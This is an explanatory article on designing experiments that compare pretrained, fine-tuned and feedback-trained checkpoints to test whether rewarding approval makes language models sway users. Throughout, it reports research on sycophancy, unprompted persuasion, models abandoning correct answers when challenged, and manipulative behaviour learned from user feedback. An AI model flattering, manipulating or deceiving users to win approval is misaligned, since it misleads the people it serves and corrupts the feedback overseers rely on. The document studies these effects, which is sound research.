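# Comparing pretrained, fine-tuned and feedback-trained checkpoints to test whether reward makes a model influence its users

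## The training stages, the proposed study and the argument it rests on

A large language model is a program that predicts how text continues. Developers turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT by training it in several stages, each of which adjusts the same numerical weights towards a different goal. They can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after any stage, and people can still talk to an old checkpoint after the training has moved on.

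One of the later training stages usually rewards the model for answers that people approve of. The worry is that the model may sometimes gain approval more easily by changing the person than by improving the answer. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue on theoretical grounds, without an experiment, that this kind of training makes chatbots more persuasive. Comparing checkpoints looks like a direct way to test this. If people talk to copies of the model from before and after the feedback stage, and the later copy shifts their beliefs, moods or choices more, the reward might be the cause. The strength of that inference depends on what else the training changed.

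### What each stage does to the model

Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens at this stage. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and adds questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, which is a plausible continuation because quiz questions often come in lists.

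Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but changes the text to requests paired with good answers, in a fixed format that marks who is speaking. Developers usually train the model to predict only the answers. Asked the same question after SFT, the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The model learns to imitate the examples token by token, and nothing in the data marks one answer as better than another.

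Feedback training introduces that comparison, and it works on whole answers. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. According to Lambert, this mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to write down, with a smaller gain in capability. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs a reward model because paying people to judge every answer from the model being trained would be too expensive.

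To build a reward model, developers take a language model, usually the SFT checkpoint itself, and change its output from text to a single number, the score r. They then fit the scores to the human choices with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

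During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting checkpoint. The reward often combines several measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things its reward signals are meant to capture. Lambert calls such a reward a proxy objective, because the score is a proxy for a judgement that is itself only a proxy for quality.

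Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reinforcement learning loop. It trains the model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Some reinforcement learning also involves no human judgement. Its reward comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs, so "RL" in a released checkpoint's name does not mean that people's approval shaped it. The order of the stages varies too. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists open models with a released checkpoint for each stage: OLMo 2 7B goes from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, Apertus 1.5 8B puts reinforcement learning before DPO and adds a final alignment stage, and one branch of OLMo 3 7B applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

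### Raters and users

Judgements come from two kinds of people. The first are raters, who are paid to follow written instructions and compare answers, often from conversations they took no part in. Raters do not always agree. Lodoen and Orchard report 76% agreement among raters whom OpenAI had screened for agreement, and 63% among Anthropic's raters.

Users give feedback in the course of ordinary use. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) describe how ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, say whether a regenerated answer is better than the first, and sometimes choose between two answers shown side by side. In their survey of 526 users in May 2023, 76% had used the thumbs, 63% had rated a regenerated answer and 29% had written a comment. They sought people who give feedback, so these percentages don't show how common feedback is among users in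 general.

The difference matters because a user who rates their own conversation is both the person influenced and the source of the reward. If a chatbot persuades someone that a risky plan is sound, and the person feels encouraged and presses thumbs-up, the change in their beliefs has helped to produce the reward. A rater who reads the same exchange the next day has no such plan to feel encouraged about. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, add that the model generally has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share on average, whereas a conversation reveals a good deal about the user.

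Raters and users are not entirely distinct. Raters can also be misled, as Wen and colleagues (2024) found with evaluators judging answers from models trained with RLHF. Some raters also hold the conversations they judge. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes paid annotators who chat with Meta's social characters turn by turn and rank the replies by how engaging they are. During the chat, these annotators are in much the same position as users.

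Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to precede a high score, even when the score came from changing the user. A reward from users can therefore favour influence without anyone intending it, and Williams and colleagues got manipulative behaviour this way from models trained on simulated users. But the incentive affects a model only if training finds behaviour that exploits it, and user feedback is sparse and noisy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages in Meta's assistant receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Nie and colleagues found users' signals unreliable even after extensive filtering. They made trained annotators' preferences the main reward and ultimately used their models of user behaviour only to select examples for imitation. Their reinforcement learning improved one reply at a time from a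 fixed conversation history, so it did not directly reward influence that builds up over many turns. Williams and colleagues did try rewarding conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce notably more harm than it had with one or two steps. A checkpoint comparison could therefore show no change in influence even if the incentive is real, because training was too weak to exploit it.

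### The study in its simplest form

Researchers randomly assign each user to the base, SFT or feedback-trained checkpoint of one model, without telling them which. Before and after the conversation, the user either rates their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 or rates their mood. Another group has an active control conversation of similar length on an unrelated, neutral subject, because people's answers change a little just from being asked twice.

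The influence of a checkpoint is the average change among its users minus the average change in the control group. The quantity of interest is then a difference between two of these figures:

rise = influence of the feedback-trained checkpoint − influence of the SFT checkpoint

The base model's figure shows how much of the influence was already there before the model had learned to act as an assistant.

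Random assignment makes the groups of users alike on average, so a large enough difference between arms must come from the checkpoints. But it doesn't make the checkpoints alike, and most of the difficulties with the design arise because the developer chose what went into each stage of training.

Existing studies already use parts of this design. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 released checkpoints, with one base, one SFT and one "aligned" version from each of seven model lineages. The training objective behind the aligned version differs between lineages (it is DPO in four of them), and the paper studies cooperation by language models, not their effect on human users. Han and colleagues came closer to the proposed study by testing real users. They trained three versions of Meta's assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and assigned users to them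 at random. Love reactions rose by 9.7% in the middle version and 28% in the strongest, relative to the version with no such reward. This design isolates the effect of a reward better than a comparison of training stages does, because all three versions share a starting point and a training recipe. But Han and colleagues measured the rewarded reaction itself, not users' beliefs or moods.

### Five premises

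Even if the feedback-trained checkpoint moved people more, concluding that rewarding the model for approval made it influence people requires all of the following.

1. *The outcome measures influence.* A thumbs-up, a longer chat or a return visit may go with a changed mind, but none of them is one. Han and colleagues found that users often give a Love reaction as a closing note, so a model can collect more of them by saying goodbye more often, which changes nobody's beliefs.

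2. *The checkpoints compared differ only in feedback training.* For released models this is usually false as it stands. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares the public OLMo 2 checkpoints and calls the results "observational contrasts", which do not isolate the effect of any one training objective. The conversational branch of Olmo 3 shows why. Its SFT stage starts from a checkpoint already fine-tuned for explicit reasoning, and its DPO stage brings in new conversations of several turns and preference pairs that a GPT model judged, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* records. Anyone who treats the step from SFT to the final checkpoint as the effect of human approval is crediting people with some judgements that a machine made. Commercial models raise the same problem. When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it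 flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, the update had combined a new reward from thumbs data with changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have played a part.

3. *The rise is not a by-product of greater ability.* This is separate from the second premise, because feedback training can itself make a model more capable. A model that explains things more clearly will change more minds, including for good reasons. In that case the training did cause the rise, but the reward favoured clear answers and the influence came along with them. The size of the problem probably depends on which checkpoints one compares. On a test of recalling information, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that OLMo 2 7B failed 194 times in 400 as a base model, 58 times after SFT, and then 49 and 48 times after the two later stages.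 On that evidence, a gap in influence between base and SFT says very little about anything except competence, and the step from SFT to feedback training is the one worth reading.

4. *People can talk to the checkpoints under equal conditions.* A base model will not reliably hold up its side of a conversation. Researchers have to coax it, for instance by presenting the exchange as a transcript for it to continue. If only the base model gets this treatment, the treatment becomes another difference between the arms; if every checkpoint gets it, the later ones work in a format unlike the one they trained on. Keeping users in the dark is also hard when one partner answers politely and another wanders off into a list of questions.

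5. *The study has enough users, questions and training runs.* Han and colleagues had a million prompts in each arm, and their 9.7% rise still only just passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.034), because the reactions are so rare. Belief scales carry more information per person than that, so a study of beliefs would not need a million of anything. More users do not help with the other two numbers, however. If every conversation concerns the same claim, the result may belong to that claim. And if each arm contains one checkpoint, the result may belong to that checkpoint, since repeating the same training with another random seed gives a model that behaves somewhat differently.

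The conclusion can easily fail, as a hypothetical example shows. Researchers split 1,200 people evenly into four groups, give each person a conversation, and ask before and after it how strongly they support a new tram line. Support rises by 1 point in the control group, 2 with the base model, 5 with the SFT checkpoint and 11 with the feedback-trained one. Subtracting the control group's rise leaves 1, 4 and 10 points of influence for the three checkpoints. The researchers report that rewarding the model for approval added the 6 points between the SFT and feedback-trained checkpoints.

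It then emerges that the developer had also used the feedback stage to make answers four times as long. Suppose a fourth checkpoint starts from the same SFT copy and gets the same amount of reinforcement learning, but with a reward that counts words and ignores approval. If its influence also comes to 10 points, the reward for approval added no measurable influence beyond what length alone produced. Only the second premise was false, since the belief scale and random assignment worked and every figure in the original report was correct. If the fourth checkpoint had scored 5 points instead, length would have accounted for 1 point of the rise, leaving 5 that the reward for approval could explain.

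## What counts as influence on a user, and how to measure it

In the tram example, the belief scale detected the chatbots' influence because they pushed users in one direction. A chatbot trained for approval might instead encourage both supporters and opponents of the tram in the views they already held. The two groups would then move further apart while the average stayed the same, and researchers who looked only at the average would conclude that the chatbot had no effect. Whether the outcomes measure influence therefore depends on which ones researchers choose, as well as on how carefully they measure each one.

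### The formula and its zero point

Nobody can see how a particular user would have answered without the conversation, which is why the definition of influence compares randomised groups. In terms of scores before and after:

influence = (mean score after − mean score before, with the checkpoint) − (mean score after − mean score before, in the control group)

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human persuaders in this way. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100 (the average of three questions), exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political subject. Randomly recruited laypeople raised agreement by 4.7 points more than the control conversation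 did. The AI models raised it by 8.2 points more than the laypeople did (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 9.7), or about 13 points more than the control. They also beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not simply subtract one score from the other. They fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

score after = constant + b × score before + effect of the issue + effect of the group

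The influence is the effect of the group relative to the control. Plain subtraction fixes b at 1, which assumes that a person who starts at 90 should end at 90 when nothing happens. But people who give an extreme first answer tend to drift towards the middle when asked again, and the regression estimates that drift from the data. With random assignment, both methods estimate the same quantity, but the regression estimate is usually less noisy.

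The active control removes the effect of being asked twice and any effect of chatting to a machine at all. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 American participants and studied conversations with AI models on twelve policy topics, half of which concerned how chatbots themselves should behave. Ten agreeable minutes with a chatbot could change someone's view on those topics whatever the two of them discussed, so about a quarter of the participants talked to their chatbot about travel instead.

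If every checkpoint shares one control group, the control cancels out when researchers compare two checkpoints, because they subtract the same number from both. They still need the control to interpret the difference. A rise of 6 points from the SFT checkpoint to the feedback-trained one could mean that influence went from 1 to 7. It could also mean that influence went from −6 to 0, with the SFT checkpoint moving users in the opposite direction and the feedback-trained one having no effect.

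### Persuading on request, persuading unasked, and agreeing

A checkpoint may argue for a position because someone instructed it to (prompted persuasion) or without being instructed (unprompted persuasion). It may also strengthen a belief the user already holds by agreeing, offering praise, or giving only the arguments that support it.

Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure how well a model persuades people when it is told to. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical procedure as asking people how much they agree with a position before and after they talk to a model instructed to change their view. Hackenburg and colleagues also worked this way, and told their models to persuade by providing information. This is a sensible way to test what a political campaign could do with a model. But a person who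 presses thumbs-up has usually asked for help with a letter or a decision, and nobody has told the model to persuade them. Rewards from such people can only strengthen what the model already does, at least occasionally, in those conversations. A prompted test could also mislead, since a feedback-trained checkpoint might score higher only because it is better at following the instruction to persuade.

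*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. In this test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a second model plays a user who doubts a claim, and a third judges whether each reply tries to persuade. The test covers 600 claims, from harmless facts to incitement to violence. All ten models tested attempted persuasion every time on the harmless claims, and most did so often on clearly harmful ones. These models had instructions to persuade, so the result measures how readily they follow such instructions.

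*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a model tries to persuade without being instructed to. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had its developer's assistant training. Before any further training, its first reply contained an attempt to persuade for 91% of harmless factual claims, 59% of harmless opinions and 23% of conspiracy theories. After the model was fine-tuned on about a thousand arguments for harmless claims, with deceptive arguments removed, attempts rose to 72% on harmless opinions and 59% on conspiracy theories, and from none to 4% on clearly harmful claims. Training can therefore make a model more likely to persuade unasked, even on subjects absent from the training data. However, the model was trained by imitation, with no reward for approval, and each result comes from a single training run.

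The test also has an important gap. Kowal and colleagues count reinforcing what someone believes as an attempt at persuasion, but their simulated users always start out doubting the claim (a belief between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100), and the test looks for pressure towards accepting it. Chang and colleagues kept that set-up. In one of their examples, the user doesn't think freshly squeezed juice tastes better than bottled. The original model answered "That's a thoughtful perspective!" and listed some merits of both, while the fine-tuned model insisted that fresh juice was better. The test is designed to catch the insistence, but a reward for approval might well favour the compliment. A checkpoint that complimented users more after feedback training could therefore get a lower score for attempted persuasion than it did before.

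Studies with human participants show that a model can influence people without being instructed to persuade them. Hewitt and colleagues only minimally prompted their models to act as discussion partners, and the conversations still shifted views relative to the travel chats, though less than in earlier experiments with instructed models. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a similar effect from chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this effect occurred even when the information was accurate and the questions were neutral. Framing alone can also influence decisions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide whether to alter US defence spending. Those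 who talked to a chatbot that framed the matter around particular values chose significantly different budgets from those who talked to a neutral one.

These experiments compare finished models with a control, so they can't show which stage of training produced the influence. But a result from Hewitt and colleagues bears on the reward. Their participants rated the six models very differently. They found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of the same qualities. Yet the models did not differ significantly in how they changed people's beliefs. That doesn't prove that the influence was equal, but it is a reason not to treat approval as a sign of influence.

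### Effects that an average hides

Rewarding a model for approval does not in itself push it for or against the tram. If supporters like hearing that the tram is a good idea and opponents like hearing that it is a waste of money, the model gets the most reward by finding out which side a user is on and agreeing. Its answers can still shift consistently toward one side, for instance if nearly everyone who gives feedback holds the same view.

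Suppose supporters start at 70 and opponents at 30, in equal numbers, and a flattering chatbot moves them to 78 and 22. The average is 50 before and after, so the influence formula returns roughly zero. To see the effect, researchers can ask which way each person leans at the start and compare the camps at the end:

strengthening = (final gap between the camps, with the chatbot) − (final gap between the camps, in the control group)

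In the control group, the gap might shrink from 40 to 38, since extreme answers drift towards the middle. With the chatbot it is 56, so the strengthening is 18 points. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average, would rise too, but it is a less precise measure because it also rises when people's answers scatter in directions unrelated to where they began.

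Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth, can do this even to perfectly rational people. In their model, a person tells a chatbot which explanation they favour, the chatbot replies with the kind of evidence one would see if that explanation were true, and the person treats the evidence as honest.

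In a simple example, users give explanation A a probability of 60% and B 40%, and each names one of them to the chatbot with those probabilities. A piece of evidence points to the correct explanation 80% of the time, but the flattering chatbot draws its evidence as if whichever explanation the user named were correct. By Bayes' rule, the 56% of users who see evidence for A raise their belief in A to 86%, and the 44% who see evidence for B lower it to 27%. Average belief in A is still 60%, but the average probability that users assign to whichever explanation they now prefer has risen from 60% to 80%. An honest chatbot would have moved average belief in A to 74% if A were true and to 39% if B were. The flattering chatbot makes users more certain without moving the group towards the truth, and a study that recorded only average belief would miss this effect.

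Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 over three rounds with GPT-5.1. The rule was that all the numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Among participants who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. With the ordinary chatbot only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as it did with deliberately sycophantic versions. A version told to be enthusiastic about people's thinking did no worse than the ordinary one, at 11.8%, so warm language was probably not what kept people from finding the rule. The problem seems to be that the chatbot chose examples that fit people's guesses. A model could learn to do this before any feedback training, since people also tend to look for examples that fit what they already think.

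Other experiments deliberately made chatbots more sycophantic, including two from 2025 that Batista and Griffiths summarise. Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced that they were in the right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. In both experiments participants thought better of the sycophantic chatbot, and in Rathje and colleagues' they were also more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that the results depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on the four political issues they studied. Cheng and colleagues compared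 a sycophantic chatbot with one designed to do the opposite, so their experiment doesn't show how either compares with no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence against expecting flattery to polarise people. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten of thirty decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, chatting brought people with opposing leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations relative to no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposing sides to move apart. Accuracy rose on the tasks that had right answers, so the most likely explanation is that the chatbot's information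 influenced people more than its flattery did. Confidence also rose even though choices became more alike, so treating rising confidence as a sign of polarisation would have given the wrong result.

The experiment also included a chatbot instructed to flatter more. With it, the camps ended up further apart than with the ordinary chatbot, but not detectably further apart than with no chat. If the ordinary chatbot were the SFT checkpoint and the flattering one the feedback-trained checkpoint, researchers would correctly report that the later stage made the model more polarising. Readers would probably conclude that the model polarises its users, even though the experiment detected no such effect compared with no chat. The report would need to give both the difference between the checkpoints and each one's difference from the no-chat control.

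Participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again in a later task (p < 0.10). This seems to conflict with the results of Rathje and Cheng and their colleagues. People may like some agreement but tire of more, so the reward would favour flattery only up to a point. This matters for the argument because rewarding approval can teach a model to flatter only where people approve of flattery.

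Wanting to come back is also a weak measure of dependence, since people may return to a chatbot only because it is good. Reliance is easier to test, by checking whether people follow wrong advice. Jones and colleagues gave students thirty reasoning questions and then had them discuss five with an AI adviser. In one experiment, the adviser argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which each student had already got right, with an average confidence of 95%. On the four earlier questions, the adviser had always been right for some students and always wrong for others. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave in to the adviser that had always been right and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Among students who did not, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. A one-line hint with no conversation persuaded far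 fewer students.

Jones and colleagues told the adviser which answer to defend and allowed it to say false things, so the figures describe prompted persuasion. Researchers could apply the method to checkpoints if they used mistakes that the models make unprompted. Feedback-trained models are a particularly good place to try it, because flattery was the tactic that Jones and colleagues found most closely associated with success. The students who got no feedback resemble ordinary users, who mostly ask about things they can't check.

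Influence on mood can be measured with the same formula, using users' ratings of how they feel before and after a conversation, but it needs a different control. Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned control participants to the same six models as the other participants, which works well for beliefs about policy. For mood, however, if feedback training has made a checkpoint cheerful on every subject, a chat with it about travel will also cheer people up, and subtracting that change would remove the effect under study. Every arm should therefore share one control conversation with the same model. Mood matters because a person who feels good may press thumbs-up regardless of the answer's quality, though a better mood is not a harm in itself.

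Behaviour matters because attitudes do not reliably predict it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated. In their final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to an AI model instructed to raise money gave 21 pence more on average, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. In later follow-ups, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A checkpoint study that measures people only straight after the chat therefore provides little evidence about lasting influence.

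### Influence and manipulation

None of these measures distinguishes good influence from bad. If someone believes a medicine is safe with alcohol and learns from a chatbot that it isn't, the formula counts that change of mind the same way it would count one caused by a lie. Manipulation is a narrower category, limited to influence that works through deception or by bypassing a person's judgement. A rise in influence after feedback training could consist entirely of corrections, so researchers need a standard for telling corrections from manipulation.

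Hewitt and colleagues' *DeliberationBench* takes its standard for acceptable influence from deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree with each other, and answers again. The change in their answers serves as an estimate of how opinions shift under good conditions. *DeliberationBench* covers 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, and compares the average change on each with the average change among people who discussed the same proposals with a chatbot. The two were positively correlated for both political questions (p = 0.02) and questions about AI (p = 0.01), but not among people who had only talked about travel. The advantage of this method is that researchers don't have to decide which policies are right. They only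 have to accept that deliberation is a fair way to change one's mind.

Good influence can fail the standard. Suppose a poll in 2022 raised support for a new voting system, several cities then adopted it, and voters there spoiled far more ballots than before. A chatbot that reports this accurately will lower support, which is the opposite of the poll's effect. Hewitt and colleagues foresee this problem, so they left out subjects such as immigration, where the relevant information had changed since the last poll, and they recommend examining large divergences individually.

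The opposite case is more worrying for a study of approval. Suppose a chatbot invents statistics that happen to support the view the deliberating citizens reached. Its users move towards that view, so the chatbot scores well on the comparison. Users' complaints would not expose the problem either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). Hewitt and colleagues accept that matching a poll's results does not show that the chatbot worked in the same way, and they advise against using the benchmark as a training target.

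A comparison of average changes would also miss a chatbot that flatters both camps equally, but the spread of opinion might reveal it. Hewitt and colleagues found that the chatbot conversations increased the standard deviation of people's answers by about 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10, whereas the polls had reduced it by about 0.13. They suggest sycophancy as a possible reason but did not test it, and the increase did not differ significantly from the one in the control group (p = 0.07).

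*DeliberationBench* is probably best used to flag conversations for researchers to read. To judge those conversations, researchers would have to check the claims in them. They could also return to the users after the final rating, tell each person which of the chatbot's claims were false and which important facts it had left out, and ask for the rating again. If much of the feedback-trained checkpoint's extra influence then disappeared, it would have depended on those errors and omissions. If the influence remained, that would be weaker evidence that it had not depended on them, because people sometimes keep a belief after learning that the grounds for it were false.

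## Which differences between checkpoints can be put down to feedback

Two released checkpoints rarely differ only in the reward, so even a well-measured rise in influence from one to the other may have nothing to do with approval.

### What changes at each step

Nearly everything changes between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. The model learns the chat format and the length, tone, layout and content of the example answers. If the examples include refusals, it also learns to refuse. Refusals alone can alter influence, because a checkpoint that declines to give an opinion on the tram will change few people's minds. A later checkpoint that answers will then look more influential, even if its arguments are poor.

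Researchers usually also have to prompt the two checkpoints differently. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked the checkpoints of four open models yes-or-no questions about everyday decisions. The base models received plain text ending in "Answer:", and the later checkpoints received a chat message. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for the open training recipe Tülu 3, answered yes or no only 51% of the time, compared with 90% after Tülu 3's SFT stage.

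The step from SFT to DPO looks closer to the contrast the study needs, but it brings in new prompts and new answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists the data used at this stage for OLMo 3 7B. In 125,000 pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's answer is better. Nobody judged these pairs. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 came from longer conversations. For Tülu 3, a GPT model judged all the pairs. Since other models wrote many of the answers, this step can also pass on those models' habits of length and tone.

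At the last step, from DPO to reinforcement learning, both recipes reward answers that pass a check, according to Blank and colleagues. A rise in influence at this step would therefore not be evidence about the effect of rewarding approval. It might reflect a gain in ability, since *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous OLMo generation, describes benchmark scores rising with the reward during this stage.

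As Blank and colleagues describe them, neither the OLMo 3 nor the Tülu 3 recipe has a stage that trains on people's judgements of answers. The closest substitute is GPT's judgements, which at best approximate a human rater's. Researchers who compare the released checkpoints are therefore studying post-training in general. The models are still valuable for studying the effect of approval, mainly because their weights and data are public, so other people can retrain them with a different reward.

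### What automated tests of flattery measure

Most comparisons across training stages use automated tests of sycophancy. A script plays the user, states an opinion or objects to an answer, and records whether the model gives way. Because no real user takes part, these tests don't measure how much the model influences people. A model that gives in to every objection might make people more certain of what they already believed, or it might have almost no effect because people may discount such easy concessions.

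Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models with questions written by a language model and found that sycophancy tends to grow with model size. Sharma and colleagues later found that people comparing answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. RLHF could therefore plausibly increase sycophancy. But Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call the evidence that it does so mostly observational, because it doesn't separate the effects of the learned reward and the training algorithm.

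The largest comparison so far complicates the story. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, 504 of them saved during pretraining. In one of their 240 moral questions, the user has baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and asks whether this was wrong. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer, and ran each question with both possible verdicts. The user then either disagreed with the verdict or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. Their measure of yielding is:

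capitulation = share of verdicts reversed after disagreement − share reversed after the neutral remark

The subtraction is essential because some models reverse their verdicts after the neutral remark alone. OLMo 3 7B reversed 46% of its verdicts this way at the end of the first stage of pretraining.

In most lineages, models already capitulated before post-training. For OLMo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers mixed instruction data into the later part of pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first available checkpoint, whereas Apertus v1 8B rarely did so until SFT raised its capitulation from 0.10 to 0.27. Between base model and final release, capitulation changed by a median of 0.11, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

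A modern base model may already have learned part of an assistant's role, which affects how researchers should interpret the base arm of an influence study. A small gap between the base and SFT checkpoints could mean only that the developers moved some of the assistant training earlier.

When a model starts to yield also depends on what the test counts as yielding. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 checkpoints from five lineages. According to Huang and Cai's summary, it distinguishes following a cue in the prompt from abandoning the model's own correct answer after a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?". The second behavior was largely absent from the base models it could measure but present after post-training. A model can therefore acquire one form of yielding in pretraining and another later.

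### The same average, different questions

Huang and Cai also recorded which questions each model yielded on. They tried to predict the final model's pattern from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for how each checkpoint answered without pressure. Base models predicted very little of it. In recipes with an SFT stage, the SFT checkpoint predicted part of the pattern and the DPO checkpoint predicted most of it. Tülu 3 8B's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for a model that other developers had trained from the same base.

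On the peanut question, disagreement raised the chance of a reversal from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own assistant, although both models started from Llama 3.1 8B. A stage of training can therefore change which questions a model gives way on while barely changing how often it gives way on average. If influence behaves similarly, a study that asks every user about the tram could find a large rise in influence or none, depending on whether the feedback stage affected that subject.

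These models branch from the same base, but each developer chose different data, objectives and amounts of training. Huang and Cai say they can locate changes in training but not isolate their cause. Their intervals cover variation between questions, but not variation between repeated training runs.

### A rise in flattery without approval

Blank and colleagues did isolate a cause. For each model, they took 1,000 factual questions it had answered correctly, objected to its answers with 11 different phrases, such as a claim that a textbook disagreed, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. OLMo 3 7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through reinforcement learning.

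Much of the rise came from the Qwen pairs, which no one had judged. Training the SFT checkpoint only on these pairs of answers from the large and small models produced a rate of 35%, while training it only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of the original rise. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on the Qwen pairs, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The two runs used the same prompts and answers, so the difference must have come from which answers were labelled as preferred.

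Their explanation is that DPO teaches a model to resemble the preferred writer and differ from the rejected one, even in ways the training examples don't show. On the same test, Qwen3-32B switched answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 new models trained on answers from other pairs of writers, the ratio between the two writers' switching rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the resulting model's switching rate (R² = 0.76).

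The obvious alternative explanation, that the preferred answers flattered people more, has little support. Blank and colleagues used a language model to check every pair. About 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a position the user had expressed. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. Only 11 examples in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise reports very little sign of sycophancy in these data, and removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

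In the official Tülu 3 release, by contrast, flattery fell slightly from SFT to DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in its preference data with answers from the two Qwen models and repeated DPO, flattery more than doubled from the SFT level. The same stage with the same objective can therefore raise or lower flattery depending on where the answers come from.

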